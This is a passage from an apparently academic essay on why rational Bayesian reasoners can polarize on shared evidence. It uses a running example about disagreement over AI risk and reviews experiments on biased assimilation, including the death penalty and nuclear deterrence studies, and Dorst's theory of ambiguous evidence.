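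In *Rational Irrationality* (2016), John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky fitted a Bayesian network to data on beliefs about climate change. They told Australian and American participants about the scientific consensus that people are causing global warming. In Australia, supporters of free markets moved further towards accepting human-caused warming than opponents did, which narrowed the gap between them. In the United States, strong supporters of free markets became less likely to accept it. In the fitted network, this drop came from a small number of American conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists. If someone expects scientists to mislead the public, the scientists' agreement on a claim can be evidence against it. The fit makes the Bayesian explanation worth taking seriously, but people who weren't following Bayes' rule might have produced similar data.

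### Questions that depend on two facts

In the AI example, one piece of evidence pushed two people apart. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) shows how a long series of public evidence can keep pushing people apart. In its example, a country is considering whether to help rebels against a foreign dictator. The right decision depends on how friendly the dictator is and how friendly the rebels would be. Citizens have followed the news about the dictator differently over the years and formed different views of him. As they learn more about the rebels, they may come to agree about the rebels but disagree more strongly about whether to intervene.

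In the formal model there are two facts, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the question is whether they match. Everyone first receives a private signal about the first fact. They then all see the same signals about the second. Suppose that each signal is right 80% of the time, and that Alice's private signal indicates 1 while Bob's indicates 0. A private signal alone says nothing about a match, so both start at 50%. If a public signal then indicates that the second fact is 1, Alice goes to 68% and Bob to 32%. Another signal like it takes them to 76% and 24%. If such signals keep coming, they approach 80% and 20%, by which time they agree completely about the second fact. In general the gap between them is

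|(2p − 1) × (2q − 1)|

where p is the accuracy of the private signals and q is the credence they share that the second fact is 1. Public evidence pushes q towards 0 or 1, and this brings out a difference that was there from the start but had no effect. Nielsen and Stewart have a starker case of the same kind, in which two people who both start at 50% see a single coin toss and end up at 10% and 90%.

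Andreoni and Mylovanov also tested the model in an experiment with signals drawn from urns, and opinions diverged as predicted. In the last round, participants learned what the others in their group had chosen in earlier rounds. They had all started with the same prior and differed only in their private signals, so this was enough to remove the disagreement, much as in Aumann's theorem. But a sizable minority kept their opposing views. On average, participants gave their own information more than twice the weight they gave to that of the five others. They did not discount information this way when they saw it directly, which suggests that they doubted other people's ability to reason from it. Disagreement grew in a way that fits a Bayesian model, but the participants who still disagreed in the last round seem to have made a mistake.

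### When endless evidence is not enough

Given enough time, evidence might overwhelm such differences. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives some support for this, but only if people assign probability zero to the same things. Seven participants in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction by AI at exactly zero. If they meant the number literally, no evidence could raise it, because odds of zero multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still zero.

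Certainty about an auxiliary belief can be just as damaging. Suppose the sceptic in the AI example is certain that fixes carry over and the concerned person is certain that they don't. Each repaired fault then divides the sceptic's odds on H by 3 and multiplies the concerned person's by 3. After five repairs, the sceptic gives H a probability below 0.05% and the concerned person gives it one above 99%, though neither started with an extreme view of H.

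Nielsen and Stewart ask what happens if the zeros concern only questions that no finite amount of evidence can settle. They split one person's probabilities, P, into two parts:

P = δ × Pₐ + (1 − δ) × Pₛ

When two people start with different probabilities, the first person's can be written as a weighted average, δPₐ + (1 − δ)Pₛ, with δ between 0 and 1. Pₐ gives probability 0 to everything the second person rules out, while Pₛ gives probability 1 to something the second person rules out. If both then see the same endless stream of evidence, and it eventually settles every question, the first person must give probability δ to their opinions merging and 1 − δ to their ending up as far apart as possible, which leaves no probability for anything in between. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is the special case in which δ is 1.

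Two people can be "as far apart as possible" in this technical sense and still make nearly the same predictions. Suppose that Ben spreads his credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin. Anna does the same with 70% of hers but puts the remaining 30% on the coin being exactly fair, so her δ is 0.7. If the coin is fair, Anna will eventually become almost certain of it, while Ben will still give exact fairness a probability of zero. Yet both will put the chance of heads on the next toss very close to 50%. Nielsen and Stewart's result removes the guarantee of consensus, but the remaining disagreement may not be about anything that anyone will ever observe.

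Disagreement about something that matters can last even when nobody assigns a zero. Let the original sceptic and concerned person, with their credences of 90% and 10% in A, observe one AI system after another. For each system, the probability of a repaired fault is 0.6 if exactly one of H and A is true, and 0.2 otherwise. The record can tell them whether exactly one of the two is true, but not which one. If every system they see has a repaired fault, their credences develop like this:

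| Repaired faults | Sceptic on H | Concerned person on H | Sceptic on A | Concerned person on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 61% | 95% | 12% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 75% | 98% | 13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 82% | 98% | 14% |
| Limit | 1.2% | 86% | 99% | 14% |

They reach the same limits if the share of systems with repaired faults settles at 60%. By then they make the same forecast for the next system but disagree about H as much as ever. If the share settles at 20% instead, their positions swap, and the sceptic ends at 50% and the concerned person at 7%. None of this contradicts Blackwell and Dubins, because the evidence never establishes whether H is true.

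### Slight uncertainty about what signals mean

In that example, the evidence was badly suited to the question. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that disagreement can also last when the evidence seems well suited to the question and people are only slightly unsure how to interpret it.

Suppose that a laboratory runs the same safety test again and again, and each test either raises an alarm or doesn't. In the standard model, people know how often alarms would occur if H were true and how often if it were false, so the long-run share of alarms tells them which is the case. Acemoglu and colleagues replace this knowledge with a probability distribution. Each person has a density f_H over the long-run share of alarms if H is true, and another, f_not-H, if it is false. Neither density is zero anywhere. Someone with a prior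 of π in H who sees the share settle at ρ ends up with

P(H | endless signals) = 1 / (1 + [(1 − π)/π] × R(ρ)), where R(ρ) = f_not-H(ρ) / f_H(ρ)

The formula does not include the number of tests. An infinite series of signals provides no more information than a single observation of the value of ρ, and people may disagree about what that value indicates.

For a numerical case, give Anna a prior of 1/3 in H and Ben a prior of 2/3. Anna expects alarms in 69% to 71% of tests if H is true and in 29% to 31% if it is false. Ben expects 74% to 76% if H is true and 24% to 26% if it is false. Each reserves 1% of their credence for the possibility that the tests are uninformative and the share could be anything. Their final credences in H depend on the long-run share of alarms:

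| Long-run share of alarms | Anna | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 0.04% | 33 |
| 30% | 0.01% | 67% | 67 |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 33 |
| 70% | 99.96% | 67% | 33 |
| 75% | 33% | 99.99% | 67 |

If the share settles at 70%, Anna sees what she expected and becomes nearly certain of H. For Ben, 70% is outside both of his ranges, so he concludes that the tests are uninformative and returns to his prior. The gap between their beliefs is never smaller than about a third. Before the tests begin, each is 99% sure of learning the truth and equally sure that the other will not. Making the ranges narrower and the reserve smaller doesn't remove the gap, as long as the ranges do not overlap.

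Acemoglu and colleagues defend the general idea that enough of a surprising signal can discredit the signal itself, though it may seem odd that Ben should abandon a test because it raised alarms 70% of the time instead of 75%. Their example is the search for a secret nuclear programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue at every site in the country would make inspectors suspect their instruments.

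Still, Anna and Ben's disagreement depends largely on the sharp edges of their ranges. When the densities are smooth, the result depends on how quickly they fall away from the share each person expects. If they fall as fast as a normal bell curve, agreement returns as the uncertainty shrinks, but if they fall slowly, as they tend to when people are also unsure how wide the curve should be, some disagreement remains. The further apart the expectations are, the larger it is. Suppose the curves fall with the square of the distance and both people start at 50%. By the formula, the lasting gap is only about 1 percentage point if they expect alarm rates of 70% and 75% under H, but 26 points if they expect 60% and 90%.

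Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that if the uncertainty is small enough, and people would agree without it, their credences stay close together for a long time before separating. Slight uncertainty therefore doesn't explain the camps on AI risk well, since they were far apart after only a few years of evidence from capable systems. Large disagreements about what the evidence means, like those between the sceptic and the concerned person, fit that history better.

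### Whether auxiliary beliefs should converge too

If people share evidence about the auxiliary question itself, their auxiliary beliefs should converge, and this should resolve the main disagreement too. When public signals cover both facts, as they did in Andreoni and Mylovanov's control condition, the probability of disagreement in their model falls towards zero as signals accumulate.

Settling A in the AI example also helps, but it only undoes the polarization and leaves the original difference in priors. Suppose that, after the first repaired fault, both people learn for certain that fixes carry over. The sceptic's credence in H becomes 3.6% and the concerned person's 18%. If they learn that fixes do not carry over, their credences become 25% and 67%. The gap between them in log-odds was 1.8 at the start, grew to 3.5 with the repaired fault, and returns to 1.8 in both cases. Once A is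 settled, they share a likelihood ratio, so further evidence moves them in the same direction and a long record would bring them together.

Without direct evidence about A, there is no such pressure. In the table of repaired faults, the sceptic's credence in A rises from 90% to 99% and the concerned person's from 10% to 14%, so they end up slightly further apart on A as well. To bring them together, someone would have to test whether fixes carry over, perhaps by repairing a fault in a small model and checking whether the same repair works in a much larger one. A concerned person might accept the result and still doubt that it applies to systems more capable than people. That doubt is another auxiliary belief, which would need its own evidence. Bayes' rule does not guarantee that the two will ever reach a question they already agree on.

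Danenberg (2025) studies how far people's beliefs can move apart when they see the same public information about several questions at once. On a single question whose answers run from low to high, one person's beliefs cannot shift upwards as a whole while another's shift downwards. With several questions, two people can move apart on each one taken separately, even after infinitely many signals, but not in the strongest sense, which takes into account how the answers fit together.

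Some agreement always remains among people who accept the same detailed likelihoods, because they must all raise their credence in whichever scenario makes the evidence most probable, unless they were already certain. In the AI example, the first repaired fault raises the sceptic's credence that exactly one of H and A is true from 82% to 93%, and the concerned person's from 42% to 68%. They converge on that claim while polarizing on H. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two people move apart on which party will win an election even though the largest difference between their probabilities on any question falls from 5/8 to 1/3.

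People benefit from this partial agreement only if they remember how their beliefs are connected. Loh and Phelan (2018), in *Dimensionality and Disagreement*, consider people who track their credence in each question separately and forget the connections, because there are too many combinations to remember. Such people can disagree forever on identical information, especially if much of it is equivocal. In the AI example, if the repaired faults continued without a break, this shortcut would move the sceptic's credence in H towards 0% instead of 1.2%, and the concerned person's towards 100% instead of 86%.

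## Biased assimilation experiments and their Bayesian readings

The examples of repaired faults and unfinished chess games show that people could disagree more after seeing the same evidence without making a mistake. We need experiments to find out whether real people do this, and whether they do it for the same reason. The most cited experiment is in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), which many have taken as proof that people distort mixed evidence to fit what they already believe.

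### The death penalty experiment

Lord and colleagues first surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment, asking what their attitude to it was, whether they thought it deterred murder, and whether they thought the research supported their view. They invited back 48 students with strong and consistent answers, half of them supporters and half opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so neither side had the better method overall.

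The students took the studies one at a time. They read a card with the result and rated, from −8 to 8, how far it had changed their attitude and their belief in deterrence. A second card described the method and some criticisms of it. The students then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote an essay explaining their answers, and rated the change in their views again. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, give the average answers:

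| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Change in belief, result only: study finding deterrence | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Change in belief, result only: study finding none | −0.9 | −1.6 |
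| Change in belief, after details: study finding deterrence | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| Change in belief, after details: study finding none | 0.7 | −0.8 |

The students rated the study that agreed with them above the one that did not, which is biased assimilation. They also said that their beliefs had moved in opposite directions, which would be belief polarization if their reports were accurate. These findings are separate, because someone can rate a study as poor and still move towards its conclusion. Guess and Coppock credit this point to Gerber and Green's *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (1999).

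There is solid evidence that people judge the same information more favourably when it suits their politics, but much weaker evidence that reading it moves opposing sides further apart. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) pooled experiments on the first effect and found an average correlation of 0.245, with almost no difference between liberals and conservatives.

### When a lower rating is correct

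Lord and colleagues accepted that a reader should be more suspicious of a herbal cure for cancer than of a result that fits what we already know, so they did not object to the unequal ratings as such.

Suppose a supporter has a credence of 90% that the death penalty deters murder, and thinks that 70% of studies on the subject are sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time. If a study then finds no deterrence,

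P(sound, and finds none) = 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.126

P(flawed, and finds none) = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

The probability that this study is sound falls from 70% to 0.126/0.276, or about 46%. If the study had found deterrence, that probability would have risen to 79%. An opponent who starts with a 10% probability of deterrence would rate this study 79% likely to be sound, and 46% if it had found deterrence.

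The supporter still has to move towards the unwelcome result. Its likelihood ratio is 0.22/0.78, which lowers the supporter's confidence in deterrence from 90% to 72%. A second study that finds deterrence has a ratio of 0.78/0.22 and brings that confidence back to exactly 90%. After both studies, the supporter gives the unwelcome one a 37% chance of being sound and the welcome one 76%. So this reading explains the unequal ratings, but not why two balanced studies would move people apart.

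It also assumes that readers cannot judge directly whether a study is sound. The students were given a description of the method, and the more such a description reveals, the less the result should affect the rating. The 90% also has to rest on good evidence, because if it is wishful thinking, the discount is unjustified too.

### Why balanced evidence might move people apart

A Bayesian explanation of the movement needs something more, such as an auxiliary belief. Jern and colleagues suggest two that the students might have held. In the first, a student thinks that researchers tend to find what experts already believe, and that the experts disagree with the student. Alice is 80% confident in deterrence but only 20% confident that expert opinion supports it. If the experts are right, a study finds the truth 90% of the time, and if they are wrong, 50%. Conflicting results are therefore evidence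 that the experts are wrong, which suggests to Alice that she is right. One study on each side raises her confidence from 80% to 88% and lowers that of Bob, whose beliefs mirror hers, from 20% to 12%.

This fits badly with how Lord and colleagues chose their participants. They picked students who thought the research supported their own side, and who would therefore probably not expect the experts to disagree with them.

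The other suggestion is that people think of deterrence as a matter of degree. Alice gives 60% to a very strong effect, 20% to a fairly strong one and 10% to each of two weaker ones. One study reports a very strong effect and the other a very weak one. Together they make both middle values improbable and leave most of Alice's credence at the strong end, so her total for the two stronger effects rises from 80% to 85%. This explains the experiment only if the students read the studies as reporting opposite extremes, and they were not asked whether they did. Both models also predict that supporters will lose some confidence after the unwelcome study, but when that study came second, supporters gained a little. Jern and colleagues point out that the original paper gives no measure of variance, so this gain may be noise, and they offer both models only as explanations that the data cannot rule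 out.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly offers a different defence in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). He argues that people examine unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, look for other explanations of it, and often find them. A good alternative explanation does weaken the support a result gives. Suppose each of the two studies has five real flaws. A supporter who spends half an hour on the unwelcome study and five minutes on the welcome one might find four flaws in the first and one in the second, while an opponent does the reverse. They started with the same studies but now have different total evidence, and both may be responding to it correctly. If this is their only difference, their views should move closer again once they exchange lists of flaws.

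Kelly's argument depends on the flaws being real. Benoît and Dubra call the students' criticisms implausible, though they add that the experiment's design prompted students to criticise. Even when the flaws are real, people who know they searched one study harder should assume they missed some flaws in the other. They also cannot expect searching to make them more confident in their view. Finding a flaw in the unwelcome study would raise their confidence, but a hard search that finds none makes that study stronger evidence against them, and the martingale property implies that these two effects cancel in expectation.

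The timing in the original experiment favours Kelly. Right after reading a result, both groups reported moving in its direction, and they moved in opposite directions only after reading the details and criticisms. But when Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure in 2014, the changes people reported right after the result cards, before reading about each study's methods, already added up to a 5.9-point gap between supporters and opponents.

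### When a whole population moves apart

Any of these accounts could explain why one supporter and one opponent diverge. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, point out that the reported result is stronger, with supporters in general moving one way and opponents the other. Explaining this requires people's auxiliary beliefs to correlate with their initial opinions, as with the repaired faults.

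Benoît and Dubra's main case is another of Plous's 1991 experiments, on nuclear deterrence. Some participants thought deterrence made the United States safer, and others thought it made the country less safe. All of them read an article about a false alarm that had raised the country's readiness for nuclear war for three minutes, until officials recognised the mistake. Each side became more convinced of its view. Benoît and Dubra call such evidence equivocal, because which side it supports depends on an auxiliary belief. People who think safety depends mainly on backups will be reassured that officials caught the false alarm, while people who think it depends mainly on the primary system will be worried that the alarm happened.

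Most of the participants already knew about the incident, and for Benoît and Dubra this is the key to the result. Their earlier paper has a numerical example. A near miss has a probability of 1/3 if deterrence is safe and backups matter most, or if it is unsafe and primary systems matter most. In the other two cases the probability is 1/6. Suppose everyone starts at 50% on whether deterrence is safe, and people differ only in their credence that backups matter most:

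| Credence that backups matter most | Before any near miss | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 68% |
| 20% | 50% | 40% | 32% |

After the first near miss, people become supporters or opponents depending on their auxiliary beliefs, and after the second, the two groups move further apart. A psychologist who recruited them between the two near misses would see the whole population polarize, even though no one is biased.

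This works only if the new evidence resembles the old. In another of Benoît and Dubra's examples, people form their opinions from evidence unrelated to the auxiliary question, and some end up at 67% and others at 33%. When they all see the same equivocal signal, two thirds of each group raise their estimates. Many pairs of people move further apart, but the population as a whole does not.

Benoît and Dubra also prove when new evidence will completely split experts who all know the same past evidence, so that everyone above some credence raises it further and everyone below lowers it. This happens if and only if the new evidence is equivocal and similar in this sense to what they already know. Shared expertise makes the split more likely because the same record has already separated the experts into higher and lower credences. Specialists who know the same history of AI failures could therefore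 be more prone to split over the next one than people who have never followed the subject.

The experiments give this theory some support. Miller and colleagues (1993) found that people reported moving apart on capital punishment, but found no overall polarization on affirmative action. The researchers thought the arguments about affirmative action might have been less familiar. Plous also asked participants whether the working safeguards or the breakdown mattered more. Those who chose the safeguards became more favourable to deterrence, and those who chose the breakdown became less favourable.

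People's shifts in opinion matched their stated beliefs about what makes a system safe. But Plous thought people decided that safeguards matter because they wanted to keep supporting deterrence. The correlation would be the same whichever came first, but Benoît and Dubra's account fails if people adopt the auxiliary belief about safety to protect their opinion on deterrence.

### Experiments that supply the background beliefs

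Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving participants their background beliefs. Jern and colleagues asked 417 people online to diagnose a patient who had one of four fictional diseases. The diseases were divided into two classes of two, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants said which class they thought more likely and how confident they were, then answered again after seeing two contradictory test results.

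In a simple version of the task, one doctor starts with probabilities of 5% for disease A1, 30% for A2, 40% for B1 and 25% for B2. Each test indicates the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. If one test indicates A1 and the other B1, the doctor's probability for class B should rise from 65% to 82%. A second doctor, who starts with the figures for the two classes swapped, should become more confident of class A. If the tests indicate A2 and B2 instead, both doctors should end up at 50%.

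The participants only partly followed these predictions. Some had to choose which of the two tests was more likely to be accurate. When the evidence called for more certainty, 43% of this group became more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition where the tests named only the class of disease. Among participants who did not have to choose, the most common response to the same evidence was to become less certain (40%). People did better when the evidence called for less certainty. In that case, 63% of those who had to choose a test and 52% of the others became less certain. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support".

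Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 people. When the evidence warranted more certainty, about 45% became more certain, compared with about 31% in the control condition. But the average gain in certainty was no larger than in the control condition, because others became less certain or didn't change. A second study gave 1,206 people new stories, such as one about acid lakes in their home state. For half of the participants, one of the possible causes meant a 5% rise in their taxes. The pattern was the same, and the tax made no significant difference to how people updated. The best-fitting model assumes a reasoner who keeps only two hypotheses in mind at a time. Such a reasoner polarizes less than a perfect Bayesian would.

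Both experiments found that a change in background beliefs can change the direction in which people update. Neither found that people readily become more extreme when they should, and neither tested the beliefs people bring to a real dispute.

### Measuring beliefs before and after

Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed. Later researchers also asked people for their position before and after seeing the evidence, and compared the two answers. According to Benoît and Dubra, three sets of experiments, including those of Miller and colleagues and of Kuhn and Lao, found polarization when people reported their own change but not when their before and after positions were compared. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, conclude that genuine polarization is "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence. They distinguish it from cases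 in which someone with no opinion forms a moderate one.

Guess and Coppock ran an exact replication with 118 people. The unequal ratings were almost the same as in 1979, and the self-reported changes went in the same directions but were two to three times as large. But as in earlier replications, people had not moved apart when their positions before and after were compared.

Their main objection is that the original experiment had no control group. In the larger study that contained the replication, they randomly assigned people to read different combinations of studies for and against deterrence. Each study that found a deterrent effect raised liberals' belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for background characteristics, and each study that found no effect lowered conservatives' belief by about 0.5 points. Both groups moved towards evidence they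 would probably have found unwelcome.

Guess and Coppock also found no backlash in two other experiments, one on the minimum wage and one on gun control. The gun control experiment involved 2,122 Americans and took place shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages could hide a few people who moved away from the evidence. A before-and-after measure can also miss some movement, because someone who starts at 7 on a seven-point scale has no room to become more extreme. But this ceiling cannot explain why people moved towards the unwelcome evidence. Self-reported change can be misleading, because people who say they have become "more in favour" may simply be restating which side they are on.

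If the before-and-after measures are right, people who read one study on each side mostly end up about where they began, like the supporter who went from 90% to 72% and back. The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also ended up about where they began after four months of argument. Different priors are enough to explain this persistent disagreement, without any auxiliary beliefs.

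### Counting the same support twice

The main objection to the Bayesian readings comes from Lord and colleagues themselves. They thought the students were wrong to use a belief to discount the evidence against it and then use the discounted evidence to strengthen the same belief. Doing so would count the belief's original support twice.

The supporter at 90% could easily make this mistake. The unwelcome study has only a 46% chance of being sound, so the supporter decides that it is flawed and ignores it. The supporter still counts the welcome study in full, which raises the credence to 97%. An opponent who does the same falls from 10% to 3%. Bayes' rule would have left them at 90% and 10%, so both shifts are due entirely to the mistake. In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019) formally model this "double updating", in which people interpret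 each signal in light of their current belief and then update on the interpretation. They show that it leads to confirmation bias and can polarize people who see the same information.

The objection does not apply to the unequal ratings, which follow from a single use of Bayes' rule. Nor does it apply to every case in which someone discounts one result and becomes more confident. In the diagnosis task, the tests that name A1 and B1 make A2 and B2 much less probable. Class A loses more credence because A2 accounted for most of its credence, while B2 accounted for less than half of class B's. The doctor has learned something new about the patient and counts the prior only once. The flaws that people find, on Kelly's account, are also new information, unless people treat a flaw as more serious because they already dislike the conclusion.

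Jern and colleagues add that a correct calculation always leaves some probability that the discounted result is accurate. People who discard the result completely will end up overconfident, even when they were right to become more confident.

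## Ambiguous evidence and polarization that can be predicted

In the Bayesian models described so far, people cannot predict which way their own opinions will move. In practice, they often can. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no opinion on whether statements that are true by definition differ in kind from statements that are true because of how the world is. Most students at Oxford thought they did and most at Harvard thought they did not, so Cohen could have predicted what he would come to think at either place. Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that such cases are common and that standard Bayesian models imply that all of them are irrational.

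The obstacle is the martingale property, which means that a standard Bayesian who expects their credence to rise on average should already have raised it. Yet once Cohen had chosen Oxford, he could expect his credence in the distinction to rise, although the choice itself was no evidence for it. Different priors, auxiliary beliefs or trusted sources can't explain this, because the property holds for each person separately. In the example of the repaired faults, the sceptic's credence falls if a repaired fault turns up and rises if it does not, and on average the two changes cancel out. An outsider who already knew what would turn up could predict that the sceptic and the concerned person would polarize, but neither of them could predict how their own credence would change.

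### Whether people can foresee their own drift

Much of the evidence for such foresight comes from everyday life. Before reading either book, Dorst expected one by Steven Pinker to make him more optimistic about the economic system and one by Thomas Piketty to make him less so. In an online post, he also cites a study of college students in which 30.3% became more liberal and 16.8% became more conservative. A reader objected that liberals may be more likely to go to college. That matters if we want to know how college changes people, but the martingale property concerns only what a student can foresee.

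The post also makes a more formal argument, using the example of Nathan, who is about to take an interest in politics. He is 50% confident that abortion is wrong and 50% confident that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between the two claims, so he is 50% confident that they are either both true or both false. But he knows that most people accept both or reject both. He is at least 40% confident that he will become a Republican who is 70% sure that both are true, and at least 40% confident that he will become a Democrat who is 70% sure that both are false. On average, he therefore expects his confidence that the claims are either both true or both false to rise to at least 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

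Nathan could avoid this by treating the claims as linked from the start, perhaps because one party may have better judgement about everything. Dorst replies that the argument still works if Nathan expects his later opinions on the two claims to rise and fall together and does not expect the covariance between the claims (a measure of how closely he connects them) to decrease.

The condition on covariance is easier to break than it looks. Suppose Nathan is 50% confident in each claim and 70% confident that they are either both true or both false. If he learns for certain that abortion is wrong, his credence in the claim about guns rises to 70%. If he learns that abortion is not wrong, that credence falls to 30%. His opinions on the two claims move together, but his credence that they are both true or both false stays at 70%. The covariance falls from 0.1 to 0 because he has settled one of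 the questions. A standard Bayesian who suspects from the start that one party is right about most things can therefore become a partisan without violating the martingale property. Cohen's case is harder to explain in standard Bayesian terms, because it involves only one question and he could foresee which way his opinion would move.

### Being unsure what it is rational to think

Dorst traces the difficulty to standard Bayesian models' assumption that rational people always know what credence is rational for them. He calls evidence ambiguous when it is rational to be unsure how to respond to it. A juror may know that her credence in the defendant's guilt is 60% and still wonder whether the evidence supports 60% or 80%. In *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2018), he argues that rational doubt of this kind is pervasive.

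Evidence is ambiguous if you should be unsure how much to change your opinion in response to it, whereas weak evidence should change your opinion only a little.

To represent this formally, we list the situations a person might be in and specify which credences would be rational in each. The phrase "the rational credence" then works like "the tallest person in the room". It picks out different things in different situations, and someone may not know which. People can therefore have credences about what the rational credence is. The smallest example has two situations, a good one and a bad one, and the person starts at 50% on each:

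| Actual situation | Rational credence in "good" before | Rational credence in "good" after |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 100% |
| Bad | 50% | 50% |

The average of the later credences is 75%, so the martingale property fails. In the bad situation, the person cannot tell whether the rational credence is 50% or 100%, and gives each a probability of one half. A standard Bayesian will object that the person has learned that they did not become certain, and should conclude that the situation is bad. Dorst answers that this objection assumes people can always tell what they have learned, which is the point in dispute.

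Without some further limit, wishful thinking might count as rational too. Dorst requires that an update have value, meaning that for every possible decision, the person expects beforehand to do at least as well by letting their later credences decide as by choosing now. When we make these ideas precise in a natural way, this requirement is equivalent to the person expecting their later credences to be at least as accurate as their present ones. It is also equivalent to nobody being able to offer them bets before and after the update that guarantee a loss.

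The update in the table is valuable. Suppose the person can pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the situation is good. The ticket is worth $50 to them now, so they should decline it. If they wait for the update, they will buy the ticket in the good situation, gaining $40, and decline it in the bad one, for an average gain of $20. Waiting also helps with a $40 ticket that pays $100 if the situation is bad. Buying it now gains $10 on average, while waiting gains $30 on average, because the person will decline it in the good situation and gain $60 in the bad one. Waiting for the update can't make any decision turn out worse, because the later credences are never further from the truth than the earlier ones.

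### Why polarization needs ambiguity

In the accepted manuscript of *Rational Polarization*, Dorst describes ambiguity as "necessary and sufficient for the rationality of predictable polarization", assuming that rational updates are the ones that have value. The theorems that directly support this claim are about a weaker kind of polarization, which he calls expectable. Someone polarizes expectably if the credence they expect to have later, on average, differs from their present credence, even if they are far from sure which way they will move.

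To see why ambiguity is necessary, suppose that people always know what the rational credence is once they have updated. Each possible later credence then corresponds to its own set of situations. If someone expects a claim to be true only 60% of the time when their later credence in it is 70%, the update lacks value. At that later credence they would pay $65 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, but they now expect the ticket to be worth only $60 in those situations. For the update to have value, they must expect the claim to be true 70% of the time when their later credence is 70%, and likewise for every other possible later credence. The average of those later credences is then their present one. So without ambiguity, an update has value exactly when it obeys the martingale property.

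Value requires less when evidence is ambiguous. A person must be at least 70% confident on the supposition that the rational later credence is at least 70%, and at most 70% confident on the supposition that it is at most 70%. They need not be exactly 70% confident on the supposition that it is exactly 70%. In the two-situation example, learning that the rational credence in "good" was exactly 50% would reveal that the situation was bad, so the person's credence in "good" would drop to zero. This looser requirement allows the average rational later credence to drift from the person's current credence.

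Dorst proves that if an ambiguous update has value for anyone who thinks the ambiguity possible, then it has value and breaks the martingale property for infinitely many priors. The proof uses a random walk between situations, where the chance of moving to a situation is the credence in it that is rational in the current one. If every possible later credence equalled its own average estimate of the rational credence, the same credences would be rational in all the situations that the walk could keep moving between. Nobody in those situations would doubt what was rational, so there would be no ambiguity. Some later credence must therefore differ from its own average estimate of the rational credence, and a prior that gives this later credence enough weight breaks the martingale property.

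### Looking for a word

A word puzzle illustrates the mechanism. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters can be completed to make a word, as P?A?ET can to make PLANET. The string has a solution if a fair coin landed heads and none if it landed tails. Suppose that when there is a word, she finds it half the time.

On the standard Bayesian treatment, all she learns is whether she found a word. If she did, her credence that there is one goes to 100%. If she did not, it goes to

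P(word | not found) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3

She finds a word a quarter of the time, so her expected later credence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as her starting credence.

Dorst thinks this leaves out what it is like to fail. A solver who has found nothing may still be missing something obvious. If somebody then whispers the answer, she may feel that she should have seen it, since she knew the word all along. A string with a hidden word may also look like a word in ways she can respond to but not identify with certainty. In his model, if there is a word that she has missed, the rational credence is 2/3 instead of 1/3:

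| What happens | Probability | Standard Bayesian | With ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word, and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is a word, and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

When Haley fails to find a word, she cannot tell whether her credence should be 1/3 or 2/3. Her average credence rises to 7/12, or about 58%, because she moves further towards the truth when there is a word than when there is none. She still expects to become more accurate, since her expected squared error falls from 0.25 before she looks to 0.17 with the standard update, or to 0.08 with the ambiguous one.

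A standard Bayesian can object that failing to find a word is ordinary evidence, and that Haley's credence should be 1/3 after she fails to find one. If the look of the string also carries information, she should take that into account too, and her average credence will return to 1/2. Dorst replies that this works only if Haley can tell for certain which signal she received. He sees no reason to assume that people can identify everything they can respond to.

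Bernhard Salow draws the opposite conclusion from the same connection. *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* considers someone who wants to believe they are popular and looks for evidence in a way they expect to favour that belief. Salow argues that such intentionally biased inquiry is impossible, and that this supports the principle that we have access to what our evidence is. If he is right, Haley's ambiguous update cannot be rational.

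The dispute is partly about how long Haley's self-doubt can last. She may know that her credence is 2/3. If she were also sure that she had responded rationally, she could infer that there was a word, because 2/3 is the rational credence only if there is one. The ambiguity therefore depends on her doubting her own response. If she learned the answers to many past strings, she could work out how often there had been a word when she ended up with a credence of 2/3, and treat her own hunches as ordinary evidence. So ambiguity is most plausible where people rarely find out whether they missed anything.

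### From a small drift to a confident prediction

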